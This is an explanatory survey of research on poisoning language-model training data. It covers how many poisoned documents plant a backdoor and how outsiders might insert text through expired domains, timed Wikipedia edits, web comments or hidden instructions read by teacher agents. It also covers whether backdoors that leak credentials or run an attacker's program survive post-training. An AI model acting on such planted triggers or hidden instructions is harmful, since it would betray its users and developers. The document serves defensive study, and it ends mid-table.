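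How training turns corrections into steps may matter too. Developers usually train language models with a version of Adam, which scales each parameter's step according to the typical size of its past corrections. Parameters that only rare examples affect can therefore move a long way. In one of Clarke and colleagues' German experiments, Adam produced backdoors with peak success rates of 88% to 98%, while plain gradient descent, which lacks this scaling, produced none. The researchers caution that the plain runs may have trained too little. None of these studies compared the two methods in pretraining, so the link to the constant number of poisoned documents is a guess.

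### Larger models may learn more from each example

Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models learned from fewer examples and were easier to poison. They reason that if extra clean data weakens the poison even slightly, the larger model size must be offsetting that effect.

This is unlikely to be the main reason for the constant count, because the count held when the researchers kept the same model and changed only the amount of clean data. It would also be quite a coincidence for compensation to match dilution closely at each of four model sizes. Compensation could still contribute, since the smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor from 250 documents.

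The agentic backdoor study by Hu and colleagues, covered in the Chinese news report *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* ("Are larger AI models easier to poison?", 凤凰网, 2026), found that larger models were easier to poison at a fixed poison rate of 0.1%. If larger models train on more text, a fixed rate also gives them more poisoned documents, so the result cannot show that they learn more from each one.

The explanations make different predictions for small models trained on unusually large corpora. Adding text without adding parameters should make poisoning harder if compensation keeps the number of poisoned documents needed constant, but should make little difference if the trigger's rarity keeps it constant.

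### General damage depends on the share

A poisoned corpus can also make a model worse at ordinary text. Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with either random characters or French answers to English prompts. The poisoned documents contained a trigger, but the researchers measured the damage on clean text without it. The same documents could therefore plant a backdoor that depends on their number and do general damage that depends on their share.

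This damage followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poison rate and the exponent *a* was not a whole number. This is surprising because Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent should generally be 2 if the training objective depends smoothly on the poison rate.

A model with a single parameter θ shows why. Suppose its error is θ²/2 on clean text and (θ − 1)²/2 on poison, so that clean text favours θ = 0 and poison favours θ = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

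(1 − ε)θ²/2 + ε(θ − 1)²/2

and the minimum is at θ = ε. The error on clean text has therefore risen from zero to ε²/2. At a poison rate of 10% the damage is 0.005, and at 1% it is 0.00005, a hundred times less. The general proof follows the same steps. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and because clean error is flat at its minimum, a small move costs only its square.

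To get a different exponent, something has to break the smoothness. Halder and colleagues show that heavy-tailed data, in which rare and extreme examples carry much of the information, can do this. Suppose a learner limits the influence of any example beyond a cutoff τ. A higher cutoff captures more of the rare clean signal but also gives poison more leverage. If the missing signal shrinks as τ^(−β) and the influence of the poison grows as ετ^γ, the two balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). The damage goes as the square of either term, so

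*a* = 2β/(β + γ)

When β and γ are equal, the exponent is 1. As the tail gets thinner, β grows and the exponent returns to 2. The best cutoff changes with the poison rate, and this change breaks the smoothness.

The result also depends on how much clean data covers each feature. For one heavy-tailed distribution in the solvable model, the damage is proportional to the poison rate ε when clean data is plentiful, but to √ε when it is scarce. When clean data is scarce, reducing the poison rate by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the damage by only a factor of 10. A single poisoned example can dominate a feature that few clean examples cover, much as it can with a rare trigger.

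For language models, Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the cutoff, because a model learns common patterns early in training and rarer ones later. In their account, the exponent starts near 1, and as training continues it falls in small models and rises in larger ones. The power law is an observation and the exponent of 2 is a theorem, but this link between them is a conjecture. The conjecture assumes a heavy-tailed structure that the researchers checked in one model of 168 million parameters.

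The claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share therefore applies to triggered behaviours, and it may not hold for broad shifts of belief. If the prankster wanted chatbots to tell everyone that tea cures colds, the planted pages would have to compete with all the genuine pages about tea and colds, so the number needed would probably grow with the corpus. A false claim about a village that no other page mentions would face no such competition, because the village's name would work as a trigger. A commenter in *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that clean data would "push back" against a general change in sentiment but not against a backdoor. The financial-advice experiment fits this view, but it involved fine-tuning and general misconduct. The experiments with 250 documents tested only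 gibberish after a trigger, so they are not evidence that so few pages could change a model's answers about a well-covered subject.

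## Can an outsider get poisoned text into a training corpus?

The experiments with 250 documents all began with the poison already in the training data. An outsider first has to get it past the crawler and the filters, and most attempts will fail. In the most detailed public estimate, which covers comments on ordinary websites, the probability of inclusion is about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker has to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. Someone who runs spam bots could do that, but it is far more work than posting 250 documents.

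### Expired domains and timed edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an attacker to alter training data. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could do this and studied the consequences.

One attack works on image datasets. Their maintainers often publish only captions and web addresses, because the images would take up too much space or raise copyright problems. Each user therefore has to download the images from those addresses. If a website's domain name has lapsed, an attacker can buy it and put other images at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 captioned images.

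The researchers bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already used this attack and found none.

Buying old domains is less useful for attacking language models. A text corpus such as FineWeb contains the text itself, so a later change to a website does not change the corpus. The new owner would have to wait for a crawler to return, and the new page would still have to pass the filters.

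The other attack targets Wikipedia, which many language models are trained on. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot preserves whatever an article contains when it is copied. In 2022, the copying program went through the articles in a fixed order, starting on known dates. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach most articles, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied.

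Such an edit fails if it comes too late or if a volunteer reverts it too soon. The researchers estimated the share that would avoid both:

share included = average over all articles of *e*ᵢ × (1 − *r*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is 1 if the edit to article *i* comes before the copy and 0 if it comes after, and *r*ᵢ is the chance that somebody reverts it first. They estimated *r*ᵢ from 18 months of editing records and made no edits themselves. With the best timing, the result was 6.5% of the articles in the English Wikipedia. Of the 35 other languages they analysed, 22 were easier to poison than English, mainly because the copying program's progress through a smaller encyclopedia is easier to predict.

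The 6.5% is a share of articles, not of tokens. An attacker would probably never reach that share, because Wikipedia can limit rapid editing and block abusive accounts. The figure is more useful as the probability that a timed edit ends up in the snapshot. To get 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot, an attacker would need 250/0.065, or about 3,850, timed edits. The program took nearly a day to copy the whole encyclopedia, so the attacker would have to make all of these edits within that day, and volunteers would probably notice.

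Both routes have changed since the paper appeared. Six of the image datasets now come with hashes, fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed, but three large datasets released later lack them. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikipedia's engineers track their work, the snapshots used to come out on the 1st and 20th of each month. Wikimedia now provides them monthly and directs users to a newer kind of export. Developers can also get the text from Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial service with a live feed of every change.

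The 6.5% figure therefore describes the 2022 process. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer chances, but a predictable date would still help. A developer who uses the live feed could take in a bad edit before anyone reverts it.

### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public pretraining corpus. Most of the rest come from a large number of unrelated websites, some of which let visitors post comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a bot's comment would reach the final corpus by measuring how many comments are lost at each step, a method they call HalfLife.

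They searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl collection and found traces of commenting software on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced genuine comments in saved copies of the pages with poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with the software used for Dolma 3 and applied Dolma 3's filters. The table shows the results of these steps for 100,000 pages.

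| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rules about length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together keep about 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the inclusion probability is

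0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For 250 included pages, the attacker has to try 250/0.0013, or about 190,000.

Most of those attempts would take little effort, because only about 6,400 of the 190,000 pages would have comments and a bot can recognise and skip the rest. However, a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a larger count from the same crawl, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, allowed posting without an account. If the attacker used only such pages, and they fared no worse in the later steps, the search would grow to about 820,000 pages, but the number of comments to post would stay at about 6,400. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages.

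They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That figure counts every suitable page in the crawl, and an attack on that scale is unlikely because it would require a comment on each one.

Whether a comment survives filtering seems to depend mostly on the rest of the page, because the filters assess whole pages. Pages with genuine comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with poisoned ones. The researchers also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival.

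An attacker would therefore gain more from choosing pages well than from polishing the text. Many of the losses in the table come from pages that are not in English, and an attacker who posted only on English pages would avoid most of those losses. Developers of open models are more exposed to this because they publish their sources and filtering tools. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain from that information. They expect smaller languages to be more vulnerable, since the same number of planted comments would make up a larger share of the available text.

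### How reliable is the 0.13% estimate?

Some of the study's simplifications make the attack look easier than it is. A saved page does not show whether the site's server blocks bots or a moderator deletes spam. The researchers confirmed that automated comments went through on WordPress, the most common commenting platform, but they used their own installation with default settings. Common Crawl had also already fetched every page in the sample, whereas a real attacker has to post before the crawler arrives and cannot be sure that it will come.

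However, the estimate assumes the attacker picks pages at random, and it covers only comments. An attacker can also build websites or post in public code repositories, as in the reported DeepSeek case. Text planted in those ways could have a quite different probability of being included.

The result also comes from a single pipeline. Frontier developers may crawl different pages and use different filters, so the figure for their corpora could be well above or below 0.13%. The little field evidence available suggests that filters can remove most crude poison. Almost none of the junk text that Zhang and colleagues traced in Common Crawl appeared in FineWeb, although the comparison is rough because the two collections cover different sets of pages.

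### Is it trivial to place 250 documents?

Writing 250 documents is easy, but getting them into a training corpus through comments requires thousands of successful posts and searching hundreds of thousands of pages. That much work would stop a casual prankster, but probably not an experienced spammer.

The new, lower estimate of the poison count still matters a great deal for this route, because it makes the attack laborious rather than impossible. Under the old percentage rule, an attacker would need to place 9 million documents in a 15-trillion-token corpus. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, that would mean trying nearly 7 billion pages, more than Common Crawl usually collects in a month.

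But the 250 documents and the 0.13% inclusion rate involve different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues' documents were long and ended in random tokens, whereas the comments were fluent English and only about 50 tokens long. If the attack depends on the total amount of poisoned text rather than the number of documents, 250 comments would not be enough. To match the 420,000 tokens in the original experiment, an attacker would need to get about 8,400 comments included, which at a 0.13% rate would mean trying more than 6 million pages.

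Neither study tested which of these is right. A long comment full of random tokens might have a stronger effect in training, but it would be more likely to fail the filters' rules about symbols. Graf and colleagues tested only fluent comments, so their 0.13% may be too high for gibberish.

### Adverts and automatic rewriting

Graf and colleagues found that adverts are not a working route for poisoned text, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of websites at once. Of more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl pages, about 93% were empty placeholders that fill only when a browser runs the page's code, and none contained a text advert.

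The researchers then reloaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run this code. Most advert slots now filled, but usually with a sealed frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. The little text that did appear was Google's automatic link suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The test covered adverts that an exchange places automatically, but not sponsored articles, which a site's owner has to approve.

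Some developers automatically rewrite web pages, which hinders some kinds of poison. To test the effect, Graf and colleagues inserted four types of poison into pages that had already passed the filters, using about 260 to 310 pages for each type. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish after a trigger survived on only 1.2% of the pages, and poison that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived on 1.0%. A claim that one company was better than another survived on 65.3%. For examples of compliance with harmful requests, the content survived on 70% of the pages but the trigger on only 6.7%. Without the trigger, the harmful content remains in the corpus, but the attacker can't activate the behavior on demand.

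If a developer rewrote every page and discarded the originals, an outsider would need about 16 million attempts to get 250 gibberish documents through, and about 290,000 to get through the same number of documents with planted claims. The figure of 250 applies to gibberish, which rewriting almost eliminates, and planted claims may need many more documents. Graf and colleagues found that such claims shifted the preferences of small models, although post-training removed much of the effect.

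The poison that Hu and colleagues used for their agent backdoor falls somewhere in between. Their more effective documents state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, for example in what looks like a routine technical note. One of their triggers is a plausible file path, so a filter that looks for strange strings has little to detect. A paraphrase might preserve the link, but the attack works only if the exact command also survives. Hu and colleagues did not test whether their documents would survive crawling or rewriting.

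### Datasets and models for post-training

An attacker can avoid the filters applied to web text by supplying material that a developer chooses for post-training. Companies buy or download example conversations, records of agents at work, and trained models to fine-tune. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), fine-tuned models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face can contain behaviour that a trigger activates.

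An attacker who distributes a checkpoint does not need to poison any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a short payload in a capable agent model, although AI agents can detect such edits. The attacker still has to persuade somebody to use the altered model. The danger falls mainly on companies that build on other people's models, because a developer that trains its own from scratch does not face this problem.

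Post-training data is mostly private. An attacker who poisons web pages makes many small attempts and expects a fraction to succeed, while an attacker who supplies a post-training dataset depends on one decision by the developer, which lets in all the poison or none of it.

If a developer has a 1% chance of adopting a dataset that contains 250 poisoned examples, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting all 250 into training and a 99% chance of getting none. If the attacker instead published 250 separate web pages, each with a 1% chance of inclusion, two or three would get in on average and the chance of all 250 getting in would be practically zero. A low average inclusion probability is therefore less reassuring for supplied datasets than for web pages. But a developer can check a supplied dataset before adopting it and can question the supplier.

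*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider can poison private post-training data. Developers increasingly train agents on records of a stronger "teacher" agent browsing websites and using tools. An attacker who controls some of those websites can hide instructions in them to take a harmful action. If the teacher follows the instructions, the action is recorded along with a trigger, and the new agent learns to repeat the action when it sees the trigger. The attacker needs to know what kinds of action the agent can take, which is often public, but doesn't need access to the dataset.

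To test this, the researchers planted hidden instructions in the environments where a teacher model worked. This produced 200 poisoned records out of about 4,000 in a simulated online shop, and 1,242 out of about 54,000 in a web-browsing test. Their experiments also included directly poisoned datasets and backdoored models. Across all the experiments, they found that a small number of poisoned records could make an agent leak confidential information on more than 80% of tasks.

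The researchers chose how much of the environment to compromise (5% in the shop and 2.3% in the browsing test), so the experiments do not show how often a real developer's teacher agent would visit an attacker's page. That depends on where the developer sends the agent. A teacher that browses the open web is much easier to reach than one that practises on copies of websites inside the developer's own systems.

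## Does a planted behaviour survive the later stages of training?

Poisoned web pages affect a model during pretraining, but the public uses the model only after post-training, and outsiders cannot reach most of the data for that stage. Only some planted behaviours survive this clean training. In experiments, a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger survived at a poison rate of only 0.001%, and one that makes an agent run an attacker's program survived at 0.1%. A planted preference for one brand mostly faded. Most of the erasure happens during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually leaves the remaining behaviours in place, and in one recent experiment it turned an almost invisible backdoor into a strong one.

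### From Sleeper Agents to poisoned pretraining

The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained models to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, when a trigger appeared, and then applied standard safety training. These backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

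However, the researchers installed these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which somebody who can only post web pages could not do. Zhang therefore put the poison into the pretraining data. Models of five sizes each trained on 100 billion tokens, then went through clean fine-tuning and preference training meant to make them helpful and safe. The table shows what remained of the four attacks at a poison rate of 0.1%.

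| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Survived, with gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeat the private prompt | Yes | Survived, and leaked more than a hand-written attack did in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefer a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

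The third result seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but the poison still had some effect. When the trigger was present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of refusing. Zhang suggests that they may have been too weak to learn to give coherent harmful answers, since they were pretrained on only about 5% of the full dataset. Safety training might not work as well on a more capable model.

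The gibberish attack worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%. The lowest rate at which the attack clearly survived was 0.001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, that is still a million tokens, about 2.4 times as much text as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. Its survival at this rate is the closest available evidence that a backdoor planted with so little text could survive post-training. But Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as chats between a user and an assistant so that the behaviour would carry over to a chatbot. Souly and colleagues used ordinary text that broke off into random tokens, which may carry over less well.

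### Brand preferences fade after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues tested a planted preference in more detail. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The poisoned data favoured one company over a competitor in one of three pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna). They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples.

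Clean models gave the attacker's company the higher probability 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points a poison rate of 0.1% added to this figure and, for each of the three poison rates, what share of the increase remained after fine-tuning. The shares are calculated from the published scores.

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning (0.1% poison) | Shift after fine-tuning (0.1% poison) | Share kept, 0.1% | Share kept, 0.01% | Share kept, 0.001% |
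|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 18% | 21% |

The poison shifted models of every size, but the larger ones lost more of the effect during fine-tuning. The fall from 40% to under 15% that Graf and colleagues report is for the highest poison rate. The decline is less regular at the two lower rates, but the two largest models never kept much more than a fifth of the effect.

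After fine-tuning, the amount of poison also no longer made much difference. In the largest model, the shift was 2.3 points at the lowest poisoning rate, 3.3 at the middle rate and 2.6 at the highest, which was a hundred times the lowest. Shifts this small could partly be chance variation between training runs.

These figures are for poison with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily find. Poison without any labels, which would look most natural on a web page, shifted the base models about as much, but after fine-tuning it had practically no effect on the two largest models.

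### An agent that runs an attacker's program

Hu and colleagues got a very different result with a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with a poison rate of 0.1%. Because the attacker could replace the program at any time, a fixed command learned in pretraining would give lasting control over what happens on the victim's machine.

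The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. They first fine-tuned it on about 150,000 examples, roughly half of them about using a terminal, then applied preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks whose results a program could check.

Each agent was tested on about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger, with 32 tries per request. The table gives the share of requests for which the command appeared in at least one try and the share of all tries that contained it. Both figures are averages over three training runs, measured after all stages of post-training.

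| Trigger | Parameters | At least once in 32 tries | Range over three runs | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
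| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% corresponds to a backdoor that works on about one try in two, which is still serious. The rare string works on fewer than one try in fifty.

The successes also cluster on certain requests. If every try with the rare string had the same independent 1.8% chance of success, the largest model would issue the command at least once in 32 tries on about 44% of requests, but the actual figure was 10.5%. Differences between the three runs explain only a small part of the gap, so some requests must set off the backdoor repeatedly while most never do. An attacker would gain more from reaching the agent in many different situations than from repeating one request.

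Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers, although the trend is less certain for the rare string, where the ranges overlap. All three sizes trained on the same corpus, with the same amount of poison, so the larger models must have learned more from it or kept more of it.

Control tests linked the behaviour to the poison. Models trained without poison never issued the command, and after post-training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests.

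The backdoor became much easier to detect during post-training. With the file path, the largest model's success rate in 32 tries averaged 30.2% after pretraining, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning and stayed near that level, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A freshly pretrained model has not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Fine-tuning taught the model that format, which allowed it to act on the planted association. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed the backdoor.

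#### Stating a rule works better than demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some demonstrated the behaviour by showing a conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how some system works. The figures above are for the stated version. With demonstrations instead, the largest model's success rate in 32 tries fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the file path and from 10.5% to 0.0% for the rare string.

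The researchers suggest that a model learns a habit of response from demonstrations, which training on clean conversations can replace, but learns something closer to a belief from statements. Post-training covers how to use a terminal but contains nothing that contradicts the belief. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The habit may also have been harder to transfer because the demonstrations used different conversation formats from the finished agent's, which an outside attacker would not know.

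#### Lower poison rates

The earlier comparison of poison counts included one run of the largest model with the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents (a poison rate of 0.01%), and one with 2,500 (0.0005%). The success rate in 32 tries was 20.0% in a run at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise at the lowest rate to chance.

At the lowest rate, the backdoor survived in that the agent issued the command on about 14 of 1,000 requests with the trigger and never without it. The success rate for a single try was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. An attacker who had to supply the trigger each time would get little use out of the backdoor.

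### Why do the two size trends point in opposite directions?

Larger models lost more of the brand preference but were more likely to keep the agent backdoor. The model sizes in the two studies overlap between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, so these opposite trends are not due to one team studying much larger models.

The most likely explanation is that clean post-training overwrites the kinds of answers it teaches but has less effect on behaviour tied to a trigger that is absent from its data. Fine-tuning on chats teaches a model how to answer questions, including requests for advice or a comparison. A brand preference appears in such answers, so clean examples can weaken it even if none of them mentions a carmaker. Larger models may generalise more widely from these examples. A backdoor is not triggered during clean training, so it produces no wrong answers to correct. Hu and colleagues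 suspect that larger models are also better at retaining such rare associations.

In Clarke and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on risky financial advice, clean data removed the general misconduct but left the triggered misconduct in place, which fits this explanation. But the model saw the clean and poisoned data together. In post-training, the clean data comes afterwards, when the model no longer sees poisoned examples that reinforce the backdoor.

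Other results show that a trigger's absence from post-training is not enough to protect a planted behaviour. In the agent experiment, the demonstrations and the statements used the same triggers and went through the same post-training, yet the demonstrations were far less effective. Zhang's four pretraining attacks also shared one post-training procedure. The attack on safety failed despite having a trigger, while the planted preferences survived without one in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

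The failed attack fits the first half of the explanation. Safety training largely teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it works directly against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. Ordinary post-training does not teach a model what to do after a meaningless string, and the gibberish backdoor survived easily. Whether a backdoor survives may therefore depend as much on how closely the clean examples resemble the situation in which the planted behaviour appears as on whether they contain the trigger.

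The surviving preferences are harder to explain, but the variety of the poison may be one reason. Zhang used 40 questions for each of 100 comparisons, whereas Graf and colleagues drew each model's poison from only 40 short questions and answers about a single pair of companies. At the 0.1% rate, their largest model was trained on about 52 million tokens of poison, so it must have processed each text more than 10,000 times. A model can memorise a text repeated that often without forming a general preference that would last. The poison in the agent experiment was far more varied, with about 500,000 documents spread over 10,000 topics and 50 writing styles.

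The studies also measured different things. A small shift in the probability of an answer can't be compared with the chance of seeing a command at least once in 32 tries. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant the same preference with and without a trigger, using equally varied text, and give models of several sizes the same post-training.

### Backdoors planted during fine-tuning

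Most studies of persistence plant the backdoor by fine-tuning an existing model, because this takes much less compute than pretraining a new one. Their results apply directly to an attacker who supplies a dataset or a finished model, but only indirectly to one who poisons web pages.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made three coding models send login credentials to an attacker when a trigger was present. At first, all three did so on every triggered test. After 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning on programming tasks, the attack's single-try success rate was 8% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for the 7-billion one and 7% for the 30-billion one, with no steady trend by size. The clean data did not contain the trigger, so clean training can weaken a backdoor without setting it off.

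An attacker who controls the model before its release can make a backdoor more likely to survive clean fine-tuning. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model extra training designed to make the backdoor last, it still worked in 74% of triggered tests after clean fine-tuning, compared with 20% without the extra training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning, while one designed to last kept more than 99%. Both methods require access to the model itself, which somebody posting text on the web does not have.

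Preference training can also remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a fine-tuned backdoor worked more than 90% of the time when 2% of the examples were poisoned. After clean preference training, a separate model rated the quality of answers similarly with and without the trigger, which indicates that the backdoor no longer worked. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiment, preference training had almost no effect. Their preference data concerned safety in conversation and had little to do with terminal commands, which may explain the difference.

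Later training can also change what a backdoor does. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter agent, then fine-tuned the agent to learn a second one chosen by the defender. This erased the first backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the first backdoor persisted, became weaker or was rerouted, so that its trigger set off the second backdoor's behaviour. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original behaviour never persisted unchanged.

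The researchers then trained the agent to ignore the second trigger, which removed nearly all the remaining original backdoors. These rates come from a deliberate attempt to remove backdoors, so they do not show how often ordinary post-training would remove them. Backdoors were also harder to remove when several were planted together, and the first step erased only about 36% of them.

Huang and colleagues found traces of the trigger in one cleaned agent's internal activity, even though the agent now answered normally. A success rate of zero therefore shows that the model no longer acts on the trigger, but the model may still recognise it.

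### When reinforcement learning rewards the planted behaviour

Reinforcement learning makes a model's better-scoring attempts at a task more likely, so its effect on a backdoor depends on whether the planted behaviour appears during training and how well it scores.

A simplified calculation shows this. Suppose a model shows the planted behaviour on a task with probability *p* and earns an average reward of *r*₁ when it does and *r*₀ when it does not. Its expected reward is

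*p* × *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₀

Let the model control *p* through a single parameter θ, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training pushes θ in the direction that raises the expected reward, with a force proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

Training strengthens the behaviour if it receives more reward than the alternative, and suppresses it if it receives less. When the trigger never occurs in the training tasks, *p* is practically zero on those tasks, so training on them does almost nothing to strengthen or suppress the behaviour. The calculation leaves out how training on one task can alter a model's behaviour on others, but it suggests why a backdoor with a rare trigger should usually survive unchanged.

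In most experiments, the planted behaviour survives later training. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes a backdoor in two coding agents, of 4 and 9 billion parameters. A short phase of reinforcement learning changed the backdoor's success rate from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller agent and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. The smaller agent became better at its ordinary tasks during this phase. Zhan and colleagues also found little change in their main test, where success rates were 8%, 20% and 7% after fine-tuning and later became 7%, 20% and 8%.

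In a second test, with the trigger placed at the earliest possible point, their largest model's success rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each test had only 100 triggered cases with one try each, so the increase is six cases, and the researchers do not know its cause. One configuration in *Sleeper Agents* had shown a similar slight increase, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

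The effect is far larger when the planted behaviour helps the model score well. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, to make them consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models used the tool in at most 0.2% of tests. The attacker can make the tool always return correct answers, so during reinforcement learning, attempts that used it received higher rewards than attempts that did not. The rate then rose to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of task used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other tasks. The attacker did not alter the data, reward or training method used for reinforcement learning.

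In the simplified calculation, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.002 when the behaviour appears in 0.2% of tries and 0.25 when it appears in half of them. The push is therefore about 125 times weaker at the start, so growth should be slow before it becomes fast. Training can reward the behaviour only if it sometimes occurs, and a rate of 0.2% is enough. At that rate, the behaviour would appear about once in a training step with 512 tries, the number Hu and colleagues used in their own reinforcement learning.

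The poison in this attack was in the fine-tuning data, and the attacker's tool has to be reachable while the developer trains the model, so poisoned web pages alone would not be enough. A command that runs a malicious program would not benefit in the same way, because it does not help solve the task.

An attacker who meets these conditions can also use the tool to plant something new. Zhang found that the tool's responses during reinforcement learning could give the model lasting biases, such as a brand preference, that affected it even when it did not call the tool. A bias acquired in the last stage of training does not have to survive a later round of clean fine-tuning, unlike the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining. A developer who checked the model in Zhang's study after fine-tuning would have seen the behaviour in at most two tests out of 1,000, so Zhang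 recommends monitoring models during and after reinforcement learning.

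## Do results from small models carry over to frontier training runs?

Results from small models probably carry over to frontier training runs for backdoors that only produce gibberish. The evidence is too thin to say whether they carry over for backdoors that make an agent do damage, or for planted opinions. The largest run in which researchers kept the number of poisoned documents fixed used about one five-thousandth of the computation that may go into a frontier model in 2026, and about one hundredth of the text.

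### The gap in computation and in text

Researchers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. A common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out the corrections. The table applies this to the largest model in each of four pretraining studies and compares it with a run of 10²⁶ operations.

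| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | A run of 10²⁶ would be larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
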